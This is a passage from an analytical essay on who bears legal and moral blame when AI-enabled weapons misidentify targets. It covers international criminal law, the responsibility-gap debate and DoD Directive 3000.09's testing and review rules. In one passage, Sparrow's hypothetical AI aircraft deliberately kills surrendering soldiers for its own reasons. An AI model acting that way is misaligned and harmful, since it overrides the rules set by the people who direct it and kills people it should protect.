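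Baker is not guilty under the Rome Statute and was not reckless, because Baker did not know about the larger risk. Baker also had no notice of a likely crime, as superior responsibility would require. Negligence depends on whether a reasonable officer would have asked where the 2% came from. Bo points out that an accuracy rate describes the data sample behind it and may not hold in new circumstances. An officer could reasonably learn this in training. As under superior responsibility, Baker would be at fault for never asking about the tests, but not for believing a false assurance.

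Lawyers are unsure how much to expect of someone like Baker. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* holds that the law of war requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons, which would count against using a system in conditions where nobody had tested it. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* finds it unclear what a commander can reasonably foresee with AI-enabled weapons and questions whether the traditional rules are fair. Scherer thinks officers would need to know both how a type of weapon learns and what the individual weapon has learned in earlier fighting, far more than a gunner needs to know about a howitzer.

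Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, like Zamani, think the "should have known" test is unworkable for such systems. They want courts to ask whether the commander acted reasonably. That test would work only if armed forces trained officers in where, when and at what risk they may use each system, so that other commanders could say what a reasonable commander would have done. Jenks and Roff also think that if a violation involving an approved weapon was objectively foreseeable, the acquisition officials responsible for reviewing it should face criminal liability instead of the commander. This would put the blame for Baker's strikes on the people best placed to prevent them. But "objectively foreseeable" sounds like a negligence test, so an official could be convicted for a lesser degree of fault than international law requires for the person who ordered the strike. The commander should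 sometimes be liable too, since Baker and the officials could both be at fault if Baker had seen the weapon fail the week before.

Two or more errors in ten engagements would be a serious warning to Baker. The chance of that is under 2% if the system's true error rate is 2%, and about 26% if it is 10%. One error would prove little, because a system with a 2% error rate produces exactly one about 17% of the time. After a second error, Baker would be on notice, as Heller and Spadaro both say of people who keep using a weapon after it has gone wrong. But Baker would get this warning only if someone examined the wreckage and reported whom the strikes had killed.

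### The dispute over the gap

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, concluded that a person would be directly liable for an autonomous weapon's attack only if they had deployed it intending to commit a crime. An operator would be unlikely to have foreseen what the weapon did on its own. Even where someone had criminal intent, operators and programmers could blame each other. Human Rights Watch thought lawsuits would do little better, because American law shields both the armed forces and their contractors. Proposals for "war torts" try to overcome this obstacle. The report called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

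Heller calls the gap real but overstated, because Human Rights Watch left out commanders who are liable for recklessness in courts that recognise it. He also expects deliberate misuse to leave traces in a weapon's orders or programming. His main argument is that the gap is a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if machines will make unpunishable errors more often than human soldiers do. Nobody goes to prison now when a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions, when wind carries bombs into a village, or when a soldier honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank.

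Heller suggests that the number of people behind a weapon could help prosecutors. If a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen, the officer who activated it may have known nothing of the flaw, but the programmer who tested it may have known all about it. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. Ohlin gave up on the accomplice label because of a difficulty that also arises here, which is that if the officer committed no crime, the programmer had no crime to aid. A prosecutor could argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer, but would then have to show that the programmer wanted the deaths or, where recklessness suffices, knowingly accepted the risk of them.

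Heller's comparison is persuasive for pure accidents, since the law excuses an unforeseeable malfunction in a missile and in a robot alike. It is weaker for misidentification. When a soldier shoots at an ambulance, a court can ask what he saw and whether he had doubts, and some soldiers will prove to have been reckless. When a machine makes the same error, nobody was looking and so nobody had doubts, and the court has to examine the earlier decision to use the machine, when the risk was known only as a percentage. Some mistakes that would be crimes if a soldier made them are therefore not crimes when a machine does. The practical effect is uncertain, because prosecutors rarely charge soldiers over such mistakes.

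Heller also compares human and machine error rates, but the number of mistakes depends on the number of strikes too. A human crew that strikes 40 targets and misidentifies 5% of them makes two errors on average. Ames's system misidentifies only 2%, but it strikes 200 targets, so it makes four errors on average.

Bo answered Heller in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2025. She accepts that the law already lets many mistakes go unpunished, but sees no reason to treat this as inevitable. Her central objection is that armed forces mostly use AI in teams with people, so human and machine errors are hard to separate. Programmers and data labellers decide what the software will recognise, and the software then influences which targets an officer considers. Militaries also publish too little about human targeting errors to provide a baseline for comparison. Heller cites Gregory McNeal's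 estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, but this share of deaths doesn't measure how often soldiers misidentify a target.

She also warns that courts may convict the wrong people. Studies of aviation accidents have found that pilots were still held responsible as automated systems took over control. Courts could treat an operator or the commander the same way. Bo expects prosecutors to rely less on direct intent and more on what people knew about the risks, and to charge more people with failing to supervise a system. Both changes would make foreseeability the central issue. Opaque software could make even causation impossible to prove.

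Heller (2025) replies in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that Bo's doubts about testing apply equally to people. No army can train soldiers for every situation or expose them to a realistic fear of death, and all weapons have error rates. He puts the burden on the state to show that an autonomous weapon will follow the law of war at least as well as human soldiers in the situation where the state wants to use the weapon. Heller agrees that researchers should study human–machine teams, but considers it an empirical question whether the software makes people's decisions better or worse. Automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong, and people can also do harm by ignoring a machine that is right.

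This is a good answer to whether armies should use such weapons, but not to who is to blame when a strike goes wrong. Even if a system halved civilian deaths, an officer like Baker could still be blamed for a test that somebody else got wrong. Bo has no war crimes case to support her fear of misplaced convictions, because prosecutors had not yet brought one over an AI-enabled strike when she wrote. Under the present rules on intent and mistake, an international court would probably acquit Baker. But a superior officer could still end the colonel's career simply for having lost confidence in Baker.

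## Philosophical arguments about accepting responsibility for the unforeseeable

Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about moral questions like whether Colonel Baker would deserve to lose a command over strikes that relied on a false error rate. Some conclude that nobody deserves blame for such a strike, while others think a commander can deserve blame by having agreed to take it.

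### Two arguments for a responsibility gap

The term comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), who was writing about machines that learn. An operating manual, he argues, normally divides responsibility between maker and user. If a candle burns as candles do and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after delivery breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Nor is it a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The argument runs as follows:

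1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the particular facts and being able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. Nobody can predict or check everything a learning machine will do in use.
3. Some of its actions are therefore outside anyone's control.
4. Nobody is responsible for those actions.

The argument depends on the word "particular" in the first premise. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may have good statistics, such as that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, but says that such a figure doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. He therefore requires that the particular event be foreseeable and treats a foreseeable risk as irrelevant. This is too strict. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, but people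 rightly blame him anyway. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer who failed to advertise the lift's dangers might be responsible for selling it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to war, with a much stranger machine. An aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine recognises the surrender and has its reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow argues:

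1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because they warned buyers of the risk or because the machine has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence the machine's choices without determining them.
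4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to fight with such weapons.

He defends the first premise as a matter of respect. Killing people when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them "like vermin", he argues, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

The premise about the commander is the weak one, and it concerns control more than foresight. Sparrow accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who ordered the barrage remains responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. His objection applies when the machine really chooses its own targets. He compares such a machine to a child soldier, who may kill more reliably than a bomb but whose actions the commander does not control. A system that mistakes a bus for a tank hasn't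 made that kind of choice, so on Sparrow's own account Baker is closer to the artillery officer. Sparrow also raises the more ordinary case of a fighter pilot who relies on software to label other aircraft as friend or foe, but he leaves open whether the pilot is still responsible if the label is wrong.

### Shared fault and unmeasured risk

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that if an agent's own choice cleared everyone else of blame, no commander could share responsibility for what a soldier did. His example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, the brigade chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but he stayed on duty. Green's guilt doesn't reduce his superiors' guilt, because they would have been negligent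 even if he had never killed anyone.

Schieman thinks a commander's job is to judge what a soldier or weapon can do reliably and set limits accordingly. The US Navy's Captor, a mine that entered service in the 1970s, launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. It must have had an error rate, but commanders could limit the danger by choosing where and when to lay it. Schieman would treat more sophisticated weapons somewhat like teenagers, giving them less freedom than they appear able to handle.

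This is a good answer to Sparrow, but it doesn't justify the full-responsibility doctrine, because Green's superiors had several warnings and the hard case is one with no warning. Schieman recognises that blaming the commander may look unfair in that case. He replies, "So much the worse for fairness," because commanders are uniquely able to make sure that their forces kill only within the rules. That may be true of soldiers, whom they train and see every day, but it is much less true of software that a contractor built, another office tested and headquarters updated last week.

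A better argument is that the commander is at fault for taking the risk. A commander who sends a system into conditions where nobody has measured its error rate may not foresee any particular death, but knowingly risks other people's lives. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* makes a similar argument about institutions: if AI leaves an accountability gap, the cause is a deliberate or negligent choice, not the technology. On this view, the commander is to blame for the same reason a drunk driver is, and explaining that blame requires no special theory of machines.

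The argument has some awkward consequences. A commander is fully at fault once the system is launched, so two commanders who take the same gamble are equally at fault even if only one of them kills anybody. The argument also excuses a commander who had a good reason to gamble, such as missiles about to hit the ship that nothing else could stop. And it applies only to people who knew, or should have known, that the risk was unmeasured. Baker thought it was 2%. If someone at headquarters passed on that figure knowing that it came from a different war, that person took the gamble, and the commander may bear no blame for taking the risk.

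### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013) defend full responsibility in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. They agree with Sparrow that blaming the programmer or the machine makes no sense, and that simply assigning the blame to a commander is unfair. But they argue that a person of sufficient standing, such as a president or a general, could agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever autonomous weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. In exchange for the prestige of high office, the person gives up the excuse that the machine did it.

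Champagne and Tonkens admit that the mechanism resembles scapegoating, since it blames someone who may have no causal link to the act beyond the agreement. They think informed consent makes it fair, and point out that ships' captains already accept blame for what their officers do. They don't endorse the weapons, and say that nobody should deploy them unless someone is willing to sign. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard later proposed a similar rule. As *A Moral Bind?* (2023) describes it, an army could use an autonomous weapon only if someone had accepted responsibility for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended.

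If this works, the full-responsibility doctrine is fair even in the hard case, because officers know the rule when they take command. But Champagne and Tonkens require consent to be informed and unforced, and an officer with a lawful order to use a system can't simply decline. They anticipate this problem and suggest that soldiers could put their unwillingness on record, and that anyone who forced another person to sign would probably become responsible instead. Applied consistently, that rule would pass responsibility up to somebody who was free to refuse, most likely a minister or a president. That person would seldom be the captain, whom the *Navy Regulations* hold responsible.

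An officer who took command in January could not have known the limits of a model that arrives in June, so accepting the post may not count as consent to responsibility for that model's strikes. Champagne and Tonkens compare the contract they propose to the consent of patients in medical research, but those patients can normally withdraw, and an officer can't do so halfway through a battle.

Even if the consent is real, it doesn't follow that the person deserves blame. A woman who guarantees her brother's loan owes the bank money if he defaults. It's fair to make her pay because she agreed to, but she hasn't broken a promise to repay, and nobody thinks less of her. Consent can make it fair to hold someone liable for something that wasn't their fault. Champagne and Tonkens reply that a person can be morally responsible for an act without having caused it. That may be true, but the guarantor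 is free of fault as well as not having caused the default, and Champagne and Tonkens want punishment to "go only to those that deserve it". If a general who signs does deserve blame, it is because deploying the weapon was reckless, and a general who deployed it without signing would deserve just as much.

The arrangement might still be worth having if it made commanders more careful. Champagne and Tonkens expect the person who signs to work hard to make sure the weapons behave properly. This is plausible, because a commander who can't plead ignorance has good reason to ask for the test reports. But the threat of blame achieves little if the commander can't affect the error rate, and it gives commanders a reason to hide errors that their successors need to know about. The arrangement may also select the wrong people, since the officers most willing to sign will often be those who worry least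 about the weapon. Champagne and Tonkens consider the objection that a new volunteer would step forward after each disaster. They answer that people learn from disasters, and suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign.

In Colonel Ames's campaign, at least one mistaken strike was almost certain, so a general who would lose office over a single mistake would be foolish to sign for the campaign. Yet human crews with an error rate of 5% would make about ten mistakes in the same 200 engagements, compared with the system's four. A blank cheque that covered only machines would therefore push commanders towards the more dangerous option. If it also covered the crews' mistakes, hardly any general would stay in office through a long war, unless the penalty was so light that it deterred nobody.

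### Paying without being at fault

Civil law often makes people pay for harm without proof that they did anything wrong, under a rule called strict liability. A firm that blasts rock may have to pay for a neighbour's cracked walls however carefully it worked. Employers may likewise have to pay when their staff injure someone at work. Mind Matters (2018) notes that a company's legal liability for its employees' actions does not make its executives morally responsible for them.

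Strict liability seems fair to a blasting firm because it chose a dangerous activity, profits from it and can insure against accidents. Little of this applies to a colonel, who may not have chosen the system, earns the same salary whether or not it works, and can't insure against the loss of a career. These reasons do apply to the state, which bought the system, gains the military advantage and can spread the cost among taxpayers. Matthias describes the same solution for accidents that are nobody's fault. If a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, society doesn't blame the technician and bears the loss collectively. Taxes and insurance exist partly for this purpose. The comparison with civil law therefore strongly supports compensating the victims of an unforeseeable strike out of public money, but only weakly supports punishing the commander.

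### The moral crumple zone

A rule that always holds someone responsible can also protect the people who built the system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that in automated systems the nearest human often absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main cases are civilian. In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed "human error", although managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about a clogging problem that set off the accident.

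In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. One pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The stall warning stopped when the angle became too extreme for the computer to accept, then sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, though Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft. Elish also criticises the certification rules, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over.

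A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's original safety features, which would probably have braked in time, were off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she might seek charges against the backup driver.

Some of these people were at fault. The Air France crew had enough information to recover from the stall, and the Uber driver may have been watching a video. Elish claims that they took blame for more than they controlled. A crumple zone can therefore exist without strict scapegoating, when someone makes a real mistake and is also blamed for everyone else's. She also distinguishes a crumple zone from ordinary scapegoating because the system's design, its certification and the press coverage can produce one without anyone planning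 it.

Elish doesn't show how common this is, and she gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the operators largely escaped blame. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when the public learns of an accident at once, when the inquiry has barely begun. Military strikes can differ because the doctrine names the responsible person before the inquiry starts. If that person had also signed a statement accepting responsibility in advance for whatever happened, investigators would have an excuse not to look at anyone else's role.

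### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, questions the assumption that every responsibility gap is bad. He focuses on choices where every option violates a serious obligation. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will fail the other, and may suffer guilt and blame whatever she does. Danaher argues that if a reliable machine makes the choice, nobody has to carry that burden, and that society should sometimes accept this without looking for a human to hold responsible. He rejects the view that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for it. For example, sending a dispute to an arbitrator can be right even if the ruling turns out badly.

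Some military decisions are tragic in this sense, such as whether to attack an enemy headquarters when the blast will probably kill the family next door. Officers probably should not be spared the burden of deciding, because dread of killing the family may be what makes them look for another way. The family's relatives would also lose the explanation that Sparrow thinks they deserve. The argument doesn't extend to mistaking a bus for a tank, which is an error and involves no conflict of obligations. Danaher would delegate a choice only after open discussion of whether it is really tragic, and only to a system that people have good reason to trust. A system with an unmeasured error rate would not qualify. He does agree with Elish that the urge to find someone responsible can produce scapegoats, and he suggests compensating victims through social insurance.

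### Blame, answers and penalties

Much of this dispute comes from using "responsibility" to mean different things. Matthias notes that calling someone responsible can mean that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or that they deserve reactions such as resentment and praise. Danaher distinguishes cases where no one can give a public account of a harm from cases where no one can be blamed or made to pay. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), think the debate about machines partly repeats an older one about how much attitudes like resentment should matter.

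Commanders are blameworthy only for taking a serious risk without good reason, when they knew or should have known about that risk. They need not have foreseen the particular death, although Matthias supposed they must. An officer who asked the right questions and got false answers that there was no reason to doubt is not blameworthy, regardless of what he or she signed.

Commanders who could not foresee a strike's outcome still have a full duty to explain their decisions, known as answerability, because that duty depends only on having made a decision. A blameless commander can still tell an inquiry what the staff believed the target was, what the tests had shown and why nobody waited for a second look. Sparrow's point about grieving relatives supports this duty better than it supports punishment, since relatives don't learn the reasons for a death from a prison sentence. But the commander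 can't explain why the software mistook a bus for a tank. The developers and testers have to explain that as far as they can. Officers will explain less if they expect every explanation to be treated as a confession.

Liability can also remain without fault, though the reasons differ for paying compensation and for losing a command. The state should pay compensation because it chose the risky activity and benefits from it. An officer can fairly lose a command without being at fault because command is a position of trust that nobody has a right to keep, and a crew may need a captain it believes in. This would justify moving Baker to another post of the same rank, but not a reprimand, which implies wrongdoing. Relief for "lost confidence" usually sounds like an accusation too, so a superior who removes a blameless officer should state publicly that the inquiry found no fault.

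## What DoD Directive 3000.09 requires and how it has been applied

Colonel Baker's trouble began before the first strike, when nobody measured how the targeting system would behave in a new war. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, should prevent this. It sets rules for designing, buying, testing and using weapons that can find or select targets for themselves. It aims to reduce failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", its term for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The directive has no procedure for deciding who is to blame for such an engagement. But it affects whether blame is fair, because a commander who misuses a weapon has little excuse if testers have measured its behaviour and instructors have explained its limits.

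Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* in 2012. It introduced an extra review for weapons above a certain level of autonomy, but Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes confusion inside the department about the review's purpose. Some leaders read it as a barrier to building autonomous weapons at all. The department replaced the text in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the new version clarified the language and was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive sets conditions and names the officials who must check them, but does not prohibit any particular weapon.

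### Human judgement without a human in the loop

The directive's best-known rule requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons that pass the directive's reviews may select and engage targets on their own, so a human need not approve every attack, although people often think the rule requires this. The human judgement can come earlier, when a commander decides where to use the weapon, for how long and against what. A separate rule requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

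The directive never defines "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase about human judgement was vague on purpose, because the right level depends on where a weapon operates. This makes sense for engineers, since a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone that hunts vehicles in a city. It helps much less after a bad strike, when two inquiries could reach different conclusions about whether the same commander used enough judgement. "Appropriate care" might be the duty that a court-martial needs for a dereliction charge, but only if somebody can say what a careful officer would have done.

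The directive also depends on a distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a group, but a general class of targets or a model of tank does not. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley is therefore an autonomous weapon. The directive is clear on this point, but Just Security criticizes the Pentagon for not explaining how narrow a target group must be.

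In a harder example, also from Just Security, the target starts as a proper group. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive, so the drones search for them one by one. If the drones then attack something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could be held legally responsible. Under the full-responsibility doctrine, the commander is responsible because the drones belong to the command, but whether the commander deserves blame depends on the preparations. Tanks usually scatter under attack, so a careful commander would have expected it and decided beforehand whether the drones should search or give up.

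### Testing, and what a test can show

Testing is the directive's main protection against failures nobody expects. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be verified (checked against its specification), validated (checked against its users' needs) and then put through realistic trials. These tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against enemies who adapt to it. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior".

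The directive defines failure broadly, to include coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error, poor interaction between people and machines, and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A weapon that follows its code exactly but hits a bus nobody planned for has therefore failed under this definition. This avoids the problem Elish found in aviation, where an autopilot could count as working correctly under the rules even though it had left its crew to handle an emergency.

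The directive requires only that failures fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it sets no numerical limit. It makes minimum thresholds of risk and reliability a research priority for one of the under secretaries. Testing can give Colonel Ames the 2% figure, but somebody still has to decide whether 2% is acceptable.

Even the 2% may be uncertain, because realistic trials are expensive and may be few. A system with a true error rate of 10% would complete 30 test engagements without a mistake about 4% of the time, so 30 engagements without a mistake only just rule out that rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out any rate above 2% takes 149 engagements in a row without a mistake, because 0.98^149 is just under 5%. If the rate changes with the light or the terrain, testers need a similar number for each condition. Simulation makes large numbers affordable,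 and the directive requires testers to use it on software changes whenever feasible, but a simulation includes only the situations its designers thought of.

The rules on what happens after the first trials matter most to Baker. Further changes to a system require more testing to make sure they have not weakened its critical safety features. The service that owns the system must also watch, in coordination with the Pentagon's testing officials, for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. Taking a system to a country with more dust, unfamiliar vehicles and enemy decoys is plainly a change of surroundings. Because the service is responsible for noticing that change, an inquiry that followed the directive would have other people to question besides Baker.

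Frequent software updates make these duties harder to meet. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that software on a battlefield weapon should do a narrow, well-defined job. They say that using a large language model there would greatly increase the testing needed, with no clear benefit so far. The department's goal of deploying new models within 30 days of release covers far more than weapons, but if it were applied to weapons, it would be hard to meet while doing this kind of testing.

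### Limits of time and place

The directive requires a weapon it covers to complete its attack within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get operator input before continuing.

This rule is useful even if nobody understands why the weapon goes wrong. A commander who cannot predict which vehicle a drone will attack can still know that it will attack nothing beyond a certain road or after a certain hour. The commander of Miller's anti-tank weapon applies the same idea by confining it to empty stretches of road. But the limits don't protect a bus that drives into the permitted area at a permitted time. Getting the operator's input also requires a working radio link. If the enemy is jamming it, the weapon has to break off the attack, which commanders may be reluctant to accept during a battle.

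### What operators and commanders must understand

The directive addresses opaque software by requiring technology and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". These personnel need not include the officer who launches the weapon. Engineers might be able to audit a system months after a strike, even if its operator could not question it at the time. The audit would help an inquiry and relatives who want to know what happened, but it would not help the operator recognize a bad target before the strike.

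The directive requires the operator's screen to be easy for a trained person to understand, make clear which actions the human performs and which the machine performs, report the system's status and show how to switch functions on and off. These rules should prevent confusion about what the machine is doing. But the screen can show that all sensors are working while the weapon attacks the wrong vehicle, and a better screen does not give the operator more time. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let people stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the weapon fires within seconds, a design can meet that definition on paper and still leave the operator too little time to decide whether to intervene.

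In defending the doctrine, Craig Martell assumed that the responsible person understands where the technology works. The directive's training requirements come close to ensuring this. The services must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities and make sure that operators and commanders understand its limitations in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in each region or specialty, must use weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and training.

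An inquiry could use these duties to determine whether a commander ignored the training or the service never provided it. But the directive contains no instruction to divide blame this way, and neither the Army's command policy nor the *Navy Regulations* makes a commander's responsibility depend on whether the service met its own duties.

### Senior review and the ways around it

An autonomous weapon intended for attack needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, when units receive it for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

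For the first approval, the reviewing officials check the weapon's plans and designs. The weapon must allow human judgement, stay within limits of time and place, and account for risks to people and things that are not targets. A preliminary legal review must be complete. Before fielding, the officials need evidence that the tests, training and interfaces work. They must also confirm that somebody is monitoring changes in the weapon's data, use and surroundings, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

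These officials resemble the person who would accept responsibility for autonomous weapons under Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, since they are senior, have seen the evidence and are free to refuse. Jenks and Roff would also have such people prosecuted when a failure was foreseeable. If a fielded weapon has a known error rate, these officials judged that rate acceptable. But the directive does not make them responsible for what the weapon does afterwards. Under the command rules, that responsibility remains with an officer who may never have seen the evidence they reviewed.

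A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Someone has to decide which differences are substantial, and a series of small updates could change a weapon greatly without any one of them seeming to need a review.

Many systems need no senior review, and some fall outside the directive altogether:

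| System | Senior review | Rules on testing, interfaces and training |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon for attack | Twice, unless waived | Apply |
| Supervised defence of bases, or of ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks | None | Apply |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | None | Apply |
| Weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected | None | Apply |
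| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon for use against equipment | None | Apply |
| Mines and cyber capabilities | None | Do not apply |
| Software that is not part of a weapon system | None | Do not apply |

The defensive exemptions cover "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, but equipment such as an aircraft can have people inside. The Patriot air-defence system can fire at incoming threats faster than a human could, and its shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003 became a lesson in testing and training. A defensive weapon of this kind needs no senior review today. There are good reasons for the exemption, since a crew under missile attack may die if it waits for human decisions, and such weapons have existed for decades. But their operators have the least time to notice a mistake.

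The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover Buchan and Tsagourias's main example, software that selects targets inside an enemy network. The software's developer might lose all contact with it, which makes limits and testing more important than for a drone that returns to base.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the officials involved requests it. The waiver covers the approvals and their checklists, but not the separate duties to test the weapon and use it with care. Without a review, though, no senior official has to confirm that the testing took place. Waivers are most likely when a war starts unexpectedly, which is also when a system is most likely to face conditions outside its tests. A commander who receives a weapon this way should at least know that the Pentagon waived the review, but the directive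 doesn't require anyone to disclose it.

### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define "weapon system". Horowitz and Kahn place decision-support systems outside the directive because commanders use them in planning, before an operator uses a weapon. Maven is software for this planning stage. US Central Command has used it in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran.

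The boundary is less clear than this, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out potential targets to operators and prioritize selected targets. The same recommendation could therefore fall under the directive if it comes from a computer built into a drone, but outside it if it comes from software at headquarters. The difference hardly matters to the officer who has to approve the target or to the people who would be hit.

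*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The software would then fall under the directive's rules on testing, interfaces and training. It would not automatically need senior review, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it. The system could still be exempt if a person selected each target from the software's list, even if that person had only seconds to look at each target.

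The department's five ethical principles for AI currently apply to decision-support software, including the one that requires testing within well-defined uses. But no directive requires three senior officials to review the evidence before the software is used, and an officer in headquarters cannot assume that anyone has checked whether users can still exercise judgement when shown a screen full of recommendations.

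### What the public knows about the reviews

After 14 years of reviews, outsiders cannot tell how well the process works. The Pentagon has not published a list of the weapons it has approved, rejected or exempted. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023), a defence technology news site, that the department could not comment on the review process "with regard to any particular weapon system". Later that year, Bajak (2023) wrote in the Associated Press article *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that a programme to field large numbers of drones might bring such decisions forward.

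Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States currently authorises no fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, and says it knows of no reports to the contrary. That reading is doubtful because the directive allows such weapons with official approval. Just Security adds that the Pentagon has never directly denied using such weapons.

The lack of known cases may be partly because armed forces can use a capable weapon less autonomously than its design allows. The American company Anduril makes the Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with each other. It advertises them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to attack, which would make them semi-autonomous in practice. The directive classifies weapons by their intended use, so a drone like this might never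 need a senior review. Changing its settings and the unit's procedures could then be enough to make it an autonomous weapon. Combatant commanders must not allow that without approval, and an officer who did would have made a clear and blameworthy choice.

Congress receives more information than the public. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project that tracks AI legislation, a further provision requires the secretary to notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice may include a classified annex.

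Such reports let legislators ask why the Pentagon skipped a review. They help the relatives of people killed in a strike much less, because the relatives cannot find out whether the weapon was reviewed, who approved it or what the tests showed. The relatives may learn only the commander's name, even if officials in Washington made the more important decision.

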